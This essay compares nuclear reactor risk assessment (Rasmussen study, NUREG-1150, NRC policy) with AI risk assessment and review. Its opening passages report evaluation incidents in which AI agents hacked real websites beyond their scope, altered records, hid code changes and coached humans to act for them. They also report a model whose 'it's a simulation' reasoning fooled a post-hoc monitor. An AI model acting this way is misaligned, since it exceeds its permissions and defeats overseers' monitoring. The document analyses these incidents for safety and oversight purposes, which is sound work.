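Earlier lists had included the general danger. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk not significant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. By mid-July, Anthropic had published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a human to act for them.

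Anthropic writes that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, because it had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic nevertheless describes the incidents as severe cases of known failings. A developer has an interest in describing them that way, and Anthropic had already revised its first account, which treated them more as operational failures. It has asked METR, an outside testing organisation, to investigate independently. The British institute had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

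This is much like Browns Ferry. Engineers knew that cables could burn, just as developers knew that an agent with hacking skills might attack the wrong target. People at Browns Ferry and in Anthropic's tests relied on a separation that did not exist, and the institute relied on an old judgement about weaker models. An AI study could easily have included these hazards and still given them a negligible probability.

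The incidents do not provide a good probability estimate either. Nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent, included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic initially found three incidents, covering six runs, in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 4 in 100,000. The rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, but they cover different models and severity thresholds, and most of Anthropic's transcripts probably involved no real connection to the internet. The institute's runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Treating them as 43 separate trials would repeat the mistake of ignoring common-cause failures.

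AI researchers have one advantage over people who study fires, because they can rerun part of an incident. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Researchers restarted it from various points in the record, and in most runs it carried on attacking, so they could say with some confidence that the model had stopped partly by luck. The Review Group had wanted this kind of evidence before calling something a near miss.

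Anthropic also found a common cause that would defeat two safeguards together. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers tested a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event, the same argument misled the monitor too. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour. A study that multiplied the failure rates of the model's own restraint and the new monitor would have greatly underestimated the chance of both failing.

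The developers and the institute have since partly adopted the Group's remedy. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious actions on real websites, including government ones. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI is adding network controls and monitors that can stop a run in progress. If an agent cannot reach the internet, nobody has to list everything it might do there. But many customers want agents that can use the web, so this defence offers little protection in ordinary use.

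### Whether an incomplete total is worse than none

A sceptic could reasonably object that a government should not publish a total it knows is incomplete, because readers remember the number and forget what it left out, as they did after 1975. The objection is older than the Reactor Safety Study. Bartel quotes a letter in which the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer doubted that the techniques of the time gave adequate assurance that analysts had considered the ways a reactor could fail.

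Refusing to calculate the risk does not prevent omissions, however. The AEC's older list of "credible" accidents was also incomplete, and it focused attention on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team could show that small leaks mattered more only because it had estimated how often each would happen. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but whether to publish the total depends on what officials will use it for.

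An incomplete total can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. Suppose a government will tolerate a one in 1,000 chance per year of some AI disaster. If the listed scenarios add up to one in 500, and the analysts have not inflated or double-counted them, the government should act, because any missing scenarios would only raise the total. If the listed scenarios add up to one in 5,000, the government has learned only that those scenarios are within the limit.

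An institute could make its figure less likely to be misused by labelling it "listed scenarios only" wherever it appears and printing the known omissions beside it, with the reason for each and, where possible, the worst harm the omitted scenario could cause. It should not multiply the total by a buffer and present the result as an estimate of the whole risk. That would hide how much the institute doesn't know, as the square root did in the control-rod calculation. Ministers can apply the buffer themselves, for example by requiring the listed total to be no more than a tenth of the limit, and say that the factor of ten is their own judgement.

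## The 1990 five-plant study and the repair of peer review

Outside review can correct a missing scenario or a bad calculation, but only if reviewers can follow the work and somebody has to answer them. The Reactor Safety Study failed on both counts. The draft went out for comment in August 1974, fourteen months before the final version, which left time for a proper review. Lewis and colleagues still called the process "defective in many ways". They found that Rasmussen's team had evaded some valid comments and that serious comments were buried among unserious ones. They also found it very hard to follow any calculation from the data to the result. Reviewers who could not trace a number could only ask about it, and the team could reply without changing anything.

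### What AEC staff told Rasmussen in 1974

In one review, the AEC's own regulatory staff (1974) called the draft "a significant breakthrough" and agreed that the risk was very low. They even thought the draft's estimate of core melt frequency was too high. But they had many objections.

The team had calculated uncertainties for individual accident sequences, but the staff saw no calculation behind the uncertainty the team gave for the final risk figures. The staff wanted a better justification for the log-normal curves, based on reliability data where possible, and a list of the ways Surry and Peach Bottom were unusual. They noticed that smoothing sometimes contributed most of a release category's probability, and would have preferred the team to carry the uncertainty about each release through the calculation. They also asked for "equations, numbers, code listings" alongside the prose.

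The staff thought the draft's treatment of earthquakes was "too shallow" to support the conclusion by Rasmussen's team that earthquakes added little to the risk. The draft put the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plant's design allowed for at between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ a year, and the chance that an earthquake at the design limit would lead to a meltdown at between 0.1 and 0.01. Multiplying the two higher figures gives 10⁻⁵ a year, about a sixth of the draft's total core melt frequency of one in 17,000.

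The Review Group raised the same points in 1978. The AEC's reviewers had already found these faults almost a year before publication, but nobody outside the team had to judge whether its answers were good enough. Because the staff agreed with the overall conclusion, their objections were probably also easier to set aside.

### Two drafts and a final version

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. Within a year, several people had pointed out that far less radioactive material had escaped than the Reactor Safety Study would have predicted. The NRC revised its estimates of such releases and then decided to reassess the whole risk at five plants. This history comes from a review in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, which the agency's executive director, Taylor (1990), sent to the commissioners. Sandia led the study, with help from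 other laboratories, universities and consultants.

The first draft came out in February 1987 and went through three formal reviews in the United States. Herbert Kouts, who had sat on the 1977 Review Group, led one committee. Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory led another for the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The most complete review came from a panel that William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles, chaired for the NRC from June 1987 to March 1988.

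According to the NRC's *Findings of the Peer Review Panel on the Draft Reactor Risk* (1988), Kastenberg's panel called its own meetings and set its own agenda. Each member wrote a separate report, and nobody asked them to agree. Members therefore did not have to soften their criticism to produce a joint text, but the NRC was left with personal opinions and no agreed order of importance.

The NRC decided to redo the study with basic changes to the method. It published a second draft in the spring of 1989 (its papers give both April and June), and the commissioners asked for another review. The agency's research office, which had produced the study, formed a committee of nine under Kouts. The members came from the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Britain, and included Kastenberg, LeSage and Rasmussen. One of their tasks was to check whether the new draft resolved the Kastenberg panel's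 objections.

| Objection to the first draft | What the Kouts committee found in the second |
|---|---|
| Documents hard to follow, with key assumptions missing | A clearer and more complete main report, but unfinished supporting volumes |
| A rushed analysis of how often cores would suffer damage | Stronger internal checks, but human error still poorly understood |
| Uneven methods and results | Consistent methods up to core damage, but not for what happened afterwards |
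| A lack of technical rigour, and new computer codes that nobody had tested properly | Tests of some codes, within the limits of time and money |
| "Seriously flawed" polling of experts | A new formal procedure, but lasting problems with choosing experts and averaging their answers |

The NRC staff also published their replies to the reviewers in an appendix. They grouped the replies under seven topics, so a reader could not always match an answer to a particular comment. The process was still a large improvement on 1975, because an independent committee then judged the replies.

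Staff and contractors answered the Kouts committee's questions, but the committee could not repeat the analyses or check whether the results were complete and correct. It reviewed the methods, so it could have missed an arithmetic error. The office that produced the study had also formed the committee, much as Saul Levine had helped to choose the 1977 Review Group. But Kastenberg and LeSage had good reason to notice if the NRC had ignored their earlier complaints.

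In the second round, the NRC took more than two years to produce the new draft and another year and a half to publish the final version, in December 1990. The committee had urged the NRC not to wait for more research, and proposed leaving any correction that would cause appreciable delay to a later document. The analysts had stopped taking in new information in February 1988, so the study was nearly three years out of date when it appeared. It did not include, for example, an industry study of accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment. That study found that the amount released depended heavily on details such as the layout of rooms and the position of doorways.

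Reactors changed slowly enough for a study with old data to remain useful, but AI models change too quickly for that. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling at the rates the AI Security Institute has reported, models would manage tasks roughly 20 to 110 times as long after the same 34 months.

### How the experts produced their probabilities

The NRC needed experts because nobody could test some of the events that mattered most, such as molten fuel bursting out of a reactor vessel under high pressure. The conference paper *Expert opinion in risk analysis* argued that when events are too rare or severe to study by experiment, the best available information is the judgement of people who have studied them. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the new procedure was a response to the Review Group's criticism of the 1975 study and the Kouts committee's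 criticism of the 1987 draft.

The technical term is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, divided it into ten steps, some of which go together:

1. The analysts chose the uncertain questions that were likely to matter most and wrote a precise statement of each.
2. They chose experts from laboratories, universities, government and industry, and looked for people who disagreed. There were seven panels.
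3. Specialists in elicitation taught the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities and to resist common biases.
4. The panels heard presentations of the evidence and discussed it, so that everyone started from roughly the same information.
5. The experts then had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and make calculations of their own, which they discussed with each other.
6. Each expert gave answers in a private session with a trained interviewer and supplied written reasons. An answer was normally a probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible value was.
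7. The analysts put the pieces of each answer together, averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, and let the panel review the result.

Experts who discuss the evidence together are less likely to disagree merely because they have read different papers. It is harder for a confident colleague to pull everyone towards one number if they answer separately.

The analysts then had to carry the spread of opinion through to the final result. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws a value from every slice. This covers unlikely values as well as likely ones with a limited number of calculations. Each calculation used one value for every uncertain input, and the spread of the answers gave the uncertainty band.

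In practice, the analysis did not capture all of the uncertainty. The best computer programs for estimating radioactive releases took so much computing time that the analysts ran them only about ten or twenty times per plant. They used simple equations fitted to those runs to produce the thousands of other results. The analysts also left out the uncertainty in how radioactive material spreads and harms people. The committee wanted readers to know that the final bands therefore covered uncertainty about the accident and the release, but not about the harm that followed.

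### How much pressure a containment can take

One question was how much internal pressure each containment building could withstand before it failed. The answer largely determines whether a core melt stays inside the plant. The panel had ten structural specialists from Sandia, engineering firms and the City College of New York, and three or four of them judged each plant. NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk* reports their combined answers. The pressures below are in pounds per square inch above outside pressure.

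| Plant | Experts | Design pressure | Range in which failure was 90 per cent likely to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zion | 3 | 47 | 108–180 |
| Surry | 4 | 45 | about 95–150 |
| Sequoyah | 3 | 10.8 | 40–95 |
| Peach Bottom, at low temperatures | 3 | 56 | 120–174 |

Most usefully, the experts agreed that all four buildings were probably at least twice as strong as their designers had required. They disagreed about how the buildings would fail. At Sequoyah, one expert expected the large equipment hatch to start leaking at 65 to 70 pounds. A second doubted that it would leak below 120 and thought the steel shell would probably tear first, while the third ruled out a hatch leak. If pressure rises slowly, a small leak can relieve it before the building bursts. A large tear releases much more radioactive material, and at Sequoyah it would probably also make the ice meant to trap that material useless.

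The combined distribution preserved this disagreement, which a single consensus figure would have hidden. The written reasons let later engineers see which calculations or experiments might settle it.

### What the study found about core damage

The results had wide uncertainty bands. In NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the top of a plant's 90 per cent band for core damage frequency is between ten and a hundred times the bottom. The Reactor Safety Study's band was a factor of five either way, which made the top 25 times the bottom. The new bands were therefore not always wider, but readers could now find out how they were derived.

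At Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, the median was around one core-damaging accident per million reactor-years, but the top of the band was above ten per million. The analysis behind the second draft put Surry at about 35 per million after allowing for repairs that operators could make during an accident. Peach Bottom, a boiling-water reactor like Grand Gulf, came out substantially lower than the three pressurised-water plants. These figures exclude fires and earthquakes, which the analysts studied only at Surry and Peach Bottom. The Kouts committee thought they should have studied fires at all five plants.

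The second draft put the mean core melt frequency at Zion, near Chicago, at about 340 per million reactor-years. One kind of accident accounted for 85 per cent of that: the plant loses the water that cools the seals of its main pumps, and the seals then leak. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had not identified this accident, which at Zion contributed about 290 per million, nearly six times that study's entire core melt frequency. The comparison is rough, because the Zion figure is a mean for one plant and the 1975 figure is a median for others. But it shows how much a missing scenario can matter at a plant whose design is vulnerable to it.

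The owner agreed to improve the cooling, fit better seals and change its procedures. The committee learned that this could lower Zion's figure to about 50 per million, close to those of the other pressurised-water plants, and asked the NRC to say so in the final version. The NRC added the recalculated figure to its graph.

It also printed a warning under the graphs that readers should view any frequency below ten per million reactor-years "with caution" because of events the analysts had not considered. A reader who copied a graph would probably copy the warning too. In 1975 such a warning would have been in a footnote or an appendix, if it appeared at all.

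### Objections to expert judgement

The committee considered expert judgement less satisfactory than a tested calculation or an experiment, and worried that another set of experts might give different answers. But it thought the realistic alternative was worse, because without a formal procedure the analysts would have made the same judgements informally and might not have written down their reasons.

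It was less satisfied with the choice of experts. The panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience, and too many members who used data relative to those who produced it. Some experts had to supply several thousand numbers each, so the analysts put only the most important questions to the panels and answered many others themselves. The study did not give human error, one of its weakest parts, the same treatment as the physics of a meltdown.

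Sometimes the analysts asked experts for an opinion when they could have done a calculation. For example, they used experts' estimate that equipment would fail 70 to 80 per cent of the time once temperatures passed its approved limit, but did not calculate how hot the equipment would get. Sandia's staff also took the expert panel's answers about pressure that built up over hours and later extended them to pressure that rose within seconds, without taking the new figures back to the panel.

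Equal weights caused the sharpest dispute. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had asked five earthquake scientists to weight eight models of how shaking fades with distance. Four of them gave one particular model no weight. The fifth, who had devised it, gave it full weight and the others none. The average was

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 20 per cent,

and this was the main reason why Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher than those of EPRI, the electricity industry's research body. EPRI had weighted three models by how well they fitted the data, and gave half the weight to one that it had checked against nearly 600 recordings from the eastern United States.

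An outlier affects the mean more than the median. If four experts put a frequency at 1 per million and a fifth puts it at 10, the median is 1 but the mean is 2.8, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 71 per cent of the mean. An outlier can be right, so dropping one is risky. E. P. Epler was the outlier on reactor shutdown failures in 1969, and he was much closer to the truth than the four manufacturers. The NRC sensibly published its earthquake results with both sets of hazard curves, so readers could see how much the results depended on the choice between them.

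The committee concluded that NUREG-1150 was a good report, but asked others to be careful about reusing the experts' numbers. It thought the cost made it unlikely that anyone would repeat an elicitation on this scale for several years. In later guidance on nuclear waste disposal, NRC staff described when a formal elicitation might be worthwhile, and expected expert judgements to supplement data and experiments.

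### Who reviews AI risk assessments

Outsiders have begun to review AI risk reports, mostly at the invitation of the companies that write them. In October 2025 METR, an AI testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage work or take other harmful actions on their own. METR accepted the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

An invited review can be honest and useful. Kastenberg's panel also worked for the organisation whose report it criticised. But the NRC was not selling reactors, and it could not easily have looked for a more agreeable panel the next time, as a company can. Readers may never hear about a reviewer the company considered but did not ask.

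The value of a review also depends on what the reviewers saw. Reviewers who read only the report can test only its logic. With test transcripts and usage records, they can also check whether the report describes the evidence fairly. To find out whether the tests missed something, they need access to the model with safeguards both on and off. The outside testers of Fable 5 found that an ordinary customer account is not enough for this. Every published review should list what the reviewers asked for, what they received and what the company refused.

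Unlike the Kouts committee, AI reviewers could repeat part of the work within days, because rerunning a test takes much less work than reanalysing a nuclear plant. Reviewers who don't do this should explain why.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

A reactor study can publish most of its event and fault trees without helping anyone cause a meltdown, but a study of AI-assisted attacks will have to withhold some details. Outsiders may then be unable to trace how it reached its conclusions, as they were with the badly written 1975 reactor study.

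Jackson and colleagues discuss tiered disclosure, in which readers' security clearances or legal duties could determine how much detail they see. Some workshop participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

That seems right for cyber attacks, because defenders already publish detailed lists of the steps attackers take. It is more doubtful for biological weapons, where the structure of the tree may be the dangerous part, since a correct list of the steps is close to a plan. An institute might do better to publish the numbers for each broad stage, such as acquiring material or releasing it, and keep the steps within each stage secret.

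Independent reviewers with security clearances also have to read the secret version. They should say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion and whether each deletion protects dangerous information.

Fear of lawsuits can also keep information hidden. A developer that tells reviewers about a dangerous weakness before fixing it may face legal claims or damage to its reputation. Workshop participants proposed a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith. This would help reviewers, but a government would have to limit it so that a company could not report a known danger, do nothing about it and then escape responsibility.

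### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and a field such as virology or network defence well, and their time is expensive. Some researchers have therefore used language models to simulate these experts. A model can answer several thousand questions, so this approach could remove the limit that workload placed on the expert panels for NUREG-1150.

The evidence on using language models to estimate probabilities is mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite AutoElicit, a system that turned a language model's knowledge into starting probabilities for statistical models. Human experts could then improve these probabilities by adding information in ordinary words. Its developers tested it on structured tasks such as medical classification, which are much better defined than questions about AI risk. Another group found that language models could give informative probabilities but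 favoured well-documented situations, and that different models gave inconsistent answers. In cyber risk, simulated experts have produced coherent and plausible estimates, but nobody has yet shown that the absolute numbers are right. Human experts disagree too much for their estimates to be a good standard of comparison.

Numbers alone do not make a panel. Suppose every pair of experts on a panel of *n* has errors with correlation *ρ*. The average of their answers is then only as good as the average of

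*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent experts. A hundred copies of one model with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.25, however many professions the prompts assign to them. If an analyst treated the hundred answers as independent, the uncertainty band would be far too narrow. Models from different companies would help, though they have learned from much of the same text.

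Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers, and that ministers may trust such estimates less even where they are more accurate than human ones. These are reasons to keep people in charge of the few questions that decide the result. Simulated experts could handle the many smaller questions, which staff answered in NUREG-1150, if analysts first put a sample of them to people and published how the answers differed.

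### A review panel for an AI institute

The institute that writes the study should not choose the review panel. A parliamentary committee or a national academy could choose it, and should appoint some members from other countries, as the NRC did in 1989. Few people understand the subject, so some members will have worked for a developer or for the institute. The panel can manage these conflicts of interest if it publishes members' connections and lets them dissent in print.

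A review panel needs people who would face the accidents as well as people who model them. For a study of cyber attacks, that means staff who have defended a hospital or a power company during a real attack. At least one member should specialise in human error, expertise that the 1977 Review Group lacked.

The members would need security clearances, a legal right to see the evidence behind the study, access to the models it covers, and paid staff. The Kouts committee worked without pay and could not redo the calculations. A small team could pick twenty numbers at random from an AI study and try to trace each from the raw data to the final result. If the team could not trace several of them, the study would not be ready for publication, whatever its conclusion.

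The panel should start while the analysts can still change their methods, and should sort other people's comments so that serious ones don't get lost. The analysts would answer every serious comment in writing, and the panel would judge whether the answer was good enough. Under that rule, Rasmussen's team would have had to defend smoothing in public in 1975 or give it up.

Finally, the panel needs a deadline. Like the Kouts committee, it should say for each fault whether the authors must correct it before publication or can deal with it in the next edition. If the panel could ask for improvements indefinitely, a reluctant ministry would have a respectable reason never to publish.

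## From the 1979 instructions to risk-informed regulation

When the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, it also had to tell its staff how they could still use the study's numbers. Hendrie sent Congress the instructions along with the policy statement.

| Use of the numbers | What the NRC told its staff |
|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other risks | State the wide uncertainty, and note how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience can confirm |
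| Ranking accident sequences or plant features | Allowed if the cases are similar enough that thin data do not spoil the comparison |
| Estimating how often a subsystem fails | Allowed only with adequate data, and only if staff can quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis |
| Using the study's accident probabilities in a decision | Never as the principal basis, though staff may compare designs if they allow for the Review Group's criticisms |
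| Using the study's model of deaths and damage | Not as a basis for licensing a particular site until analysts have refined and tested it |

The NRC trusted comparisons more than absolute values because some errors cancel in a ratio. Suppose analysts put one design at 4 core melts per million reactor-years and another at 12, and both figures are ten times too low because of the same mistake. The second design is still three times as dangerous as the first. But if the legal limit is 50 per million, the second design appears to meet it when its true rate is 120. The errors cancel only if they affect both designs. If the analysts leave out fires and only one plant has badly separated cables, they may also rank the plants wrongly, which is why the NRC insisted on comparing similar cases.

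The commissioners also listed the work they thought the method suited best, including resolving safety problems common to many plants, writing new requirements, checking old ones, evaluating new designs, and deciding what to research and inspect. They asked for detailed procedures by the end of June 1979, but a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down in March.

### The safety goals of 1986

Two major investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). If regulators were going to calculate risks, they also needed to decide how much risk was too much. The NRC issued a first statement of safety goals in 1983, evaluated it, and adopted a final version in 1986.

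The NRC set two numerical objectives. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people living in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective is a risk of at most one in 2 million a year. If cancer from other causes kills one in 500 each year, the second is at most one in 500,000 a year.

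These objectives compare reactors with everyday dangers, as the disowned summary had done. But this time the commissioners, who were entitled to decide what risk was acceptable, made the comparison in a policy statement, and the analysts didn't have to defend it.

Deaths are hard to calculate because they depend on weather, evacuation and the effects of low doses of radiation. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a substitute for the cancer risk and large early release frequency as a substitute for the risk of prompt death. A large early release is an accident that releases a lot of radioactive material before people can get away. The usual benchmarks are one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release.

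The safety goals helped the NRC decide whether to impose a new requirement on many plants at once. They were not a regulation, and the NRC did not use them to license individual plants. In another document, the NRC warned against expecting "unambiguous yes-or-no answers" from comparing risk estimates with guidelines derived from the goals. Zion shows why this flexibility was useful. Its estimated core melt frequency of 340 per million reactor-years was more than three times the benchmark. A strict limit might have forced the NRC to choose between closing the plant and disputing the estimate. Instead, the owner agreed to fix the pump seals.

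### The advisers' complaint of 1991

By 1991 the NRC's staff were using risk estimates in many kinds of decisions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress requires, thought the staff were using them badly. Its members included Harold Lewis, who had chaired the Review Group. The NRC later printed the committee's July 1991 letter in a review of its staff's work.

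The committee complained that staff quoted core damage probabilities to three significant figures, though even the first was rarely accurate enough to matter much in a decision. When members asked about uncertainty, they often got unsatisfactory answers, "some perhaps invented on the spot". Staff also used the total probability of a core melt or of deaths as a cut-off, although the committee considered these totals among the weakest results of a PRA.

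The letter also criticised misplaced caution. Analysts often made pessimistic assumptions, and regulators then added a margin of their own. If an analyst doubles each of four numbers that are multiplied together, and a regulator then demands a tenfold margin, the result is 160 times stricter than a realistic estimate would require, and neither may know it. The committee wanted analysts to be realistic and regulators to add the caution openly. It also suggested a rule for how confident the NRC had to be before acting, which would take account of the consequences of being wrong.

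The agency's executive director disagreed with most of this. The committee quoted his reply in NRC's *The Consistent Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a second letter that December. He saw no major problems, called the existing pattern of use "entirely appropriate", and did not think formal decision rules were practical yet. The committee answered that he had misunderstood its point about quality and confused uncertainty with unreliability.

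The director had nevertheless set up a working group, and its survey largely supported the committee. Of the roughly 80 staff who responded, about half had less than a year's experience with methods such as fault trees, and two-thirds had little experience with related skills such as statistics. Many had little or no written guidance. The respondents were already using PRA, so the rest of the agency probably knew less about it.

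### The 1995 policy

The working group's report came out in 1994, and the NRC followed it with a formal policy, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). The commissioners wanted staff to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the older rules and their fixed list of accidents. Staff were to make estimates as realistic as practicable and open the supporting data to public review.

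PRA also had to support defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single barrier or system. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) lists the layers: preventing accidents, limiting them, containing radioactive material, choosing a suitable site and preparing for emergencies. These layers and the older rules protect against accidents that nobody has included in a PRA. The inspectors also noticed that the policy never explicitly defined "risk", and that the NRC had still not revised it.

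One commenter on the draft policy feared that the NRC would use PRA mainly to remove rules, and another that it would add a new layer of rules. The NRC replied that it could do either, and that owners had to obey existing rules until the agency changed them. It refused requests to let individual plants use the safety goals to get relief from requirements. It also refused to grade the severity of violations by PRA results alone. By then the agency had asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses, and most had responded with a PRA, but the commissioners thought these studies too inconsistent to be a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

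### How a plant asks to relax a requirement

The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998, according to Bartel, to explain how owners could use PRA when they asked to change the terms of a licence. The version of January 2018, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), gives these guidelines for core damage frequency:

| Increase per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
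|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | It considers the request, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | It considers the request only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 100 in a million |
| Above 10 in a million | It does not normally consider the request |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. All of the figures are means, not medians.

The imaginary plant from earlier loses outside power once in ten years. Each of its two emergency generators fails 2 per cent of the time, bad fuel disables both 0.06 per cent of the time, and the steam-driven pump fails 5 per cent of the time. The owner may take each generator out of service for 3 days a year but wants 14, so that mechanics can do major repairs while the reactor runs.

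While one generator is out, emergency power fails with probability 0.02 + 0.0006 = 0.0206. The core melt frequency during that time is

0.1 × 0.0206 × 0.05 = 103 per million reactor-years,

compared with 5 per million when both generators are available. The change adds 11 days for each generator, or 22 days a year, so the increase is

(103 − 5) × 22/365 = 5.9 per million reactor-years.

The request falls in the middle band. If all the plant's accidents add up to 40 per million, the new total is about 46. That is well under 100, so the request passes the numerical test.

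The number covers only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also preserve defence in depth, keep enough safety margin, and comply with current regulations unless the owner asks for an exemption. The owner must then monitor the results. Defence in depth is the hardest principle to satisfy here, because for four weeks a year the plant would depend on the steam pump if its one available generator failed during a power cut. NRC staff might ask the owner to bring in a portable generator with its own fuel. If the portable generator fails one time in ten, the increase drops to about 0.3 per million. For safety margins, the owner would have to show that the remaining generator could carry the load that the plant's safety analysis requires. Monitoring would show whether repairs took 14 days and whether the generators started as reliably as the owner had assumed.

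If that last assumption is wrong and each generator fails 4 per cent of the time, the original request raises the frequency by about 12 per million, and the NRC would not normally consider it. The NRC calls the boundaries between its bands approximate and examines a request more carefully the closer it is to a boundary. It could have allowed larger increases in risk at plants that were already safe enough, but chose not to because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

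### The critique of 2000

In August 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report arguing that plant risk studies were too poor for the way the NRC was using them. The group pointed to pairs of plants with similar designs but different results. Watts Bar in Tennessee, for example, was first estimated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, which has the same reactor design and owner. After recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two.

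In its report, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the NRC of increasing the risk to Americans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave this as one reason for reviewing the report in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. The committee had already questioned the report's author, David Lochbaum, in public (transcript, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000). Members replied that plants with the same reactor often have different pumps and pipework, and that two teams studying the same plant would get different answers. This is a reasonable defence of the analysts, but the second point also means that a plant owner's result depends partly on whom the owner hires.

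NRC researchers' comparison of owners' studies with operating records gave Lochbaum better evidence than the pairs of plants. Every owner had assumed that one emergency cooling system in boiling-water reactors was more reliable than the records showed. For another system, the uncertainty ranges from the owners' studies and the records did not overlap at 7 of 30 plants. Estimates for individual pumps did not show the same bias, so he suspected that owners and the NRC counted system failures differently. He worried that an owner who wanted a change could adjust the inputs until the risk looked acceptable.

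George Apostolakis, the committee's vice chairman, told Lochbaum he was "absolutely right" about the need for controls and said the records were an excellent argument for using each plant's own data. But he asked whether the NRC had ever made a wrong decision because of a bad study. Lochbaum had not looked for examples. Apostolakis also objected that PRA was only one of five inputs to a decision. Lochbaum answered that one input could still get 99 per cent of the weight, and mentioned a steam generator inspection at Indian Point 2 that staff had set aside as unimportant.

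Another member, Dana Powers, said that an error of a factor of two or three in a plant's total risk hardly mattered, because the NRC looked mainly at the change in risk. That is true of the total, but in the generator example a twofold error in one input also doubled the change in risk. Apostolakis made the better argument, that the fair test was whether regulators made better decisions with PRA than without it. The older rules had missed many of the same faults. Lochbaum agreed, and wanted the NRC to set standards for the studies before relying on them further. The NRC's current guide refers owners to such a standard, written by two engineering societies.

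### What the AI laws ask for

AI regulators are at a much earlier stage of this process. The European Union, California and New York all ask developers to assess severe risks, but none sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must also choose measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and justify their choice. They may add risk estimates to the tier definitions. They agree to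 go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They choose their own thresholds and don't have to state a probability. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

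The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", though it gave no number for "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they set their own thresholds, as in California.

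All three therefore resemble the NRC's position before 1983, when it had a method for estimating risk but no official statement of how much was acceptable. But now the developer, rather than the regulator, decides how much risk is acceptable.

### A fixed tolerance for AI risk

One proposal is for a regulator to set a limit on risk, or risk threshold, and compare each developer's estimate with it. For example, the regulator might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered this more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns the harm itself. But they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide releases directly, so they recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk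 thresholds to help choose them.

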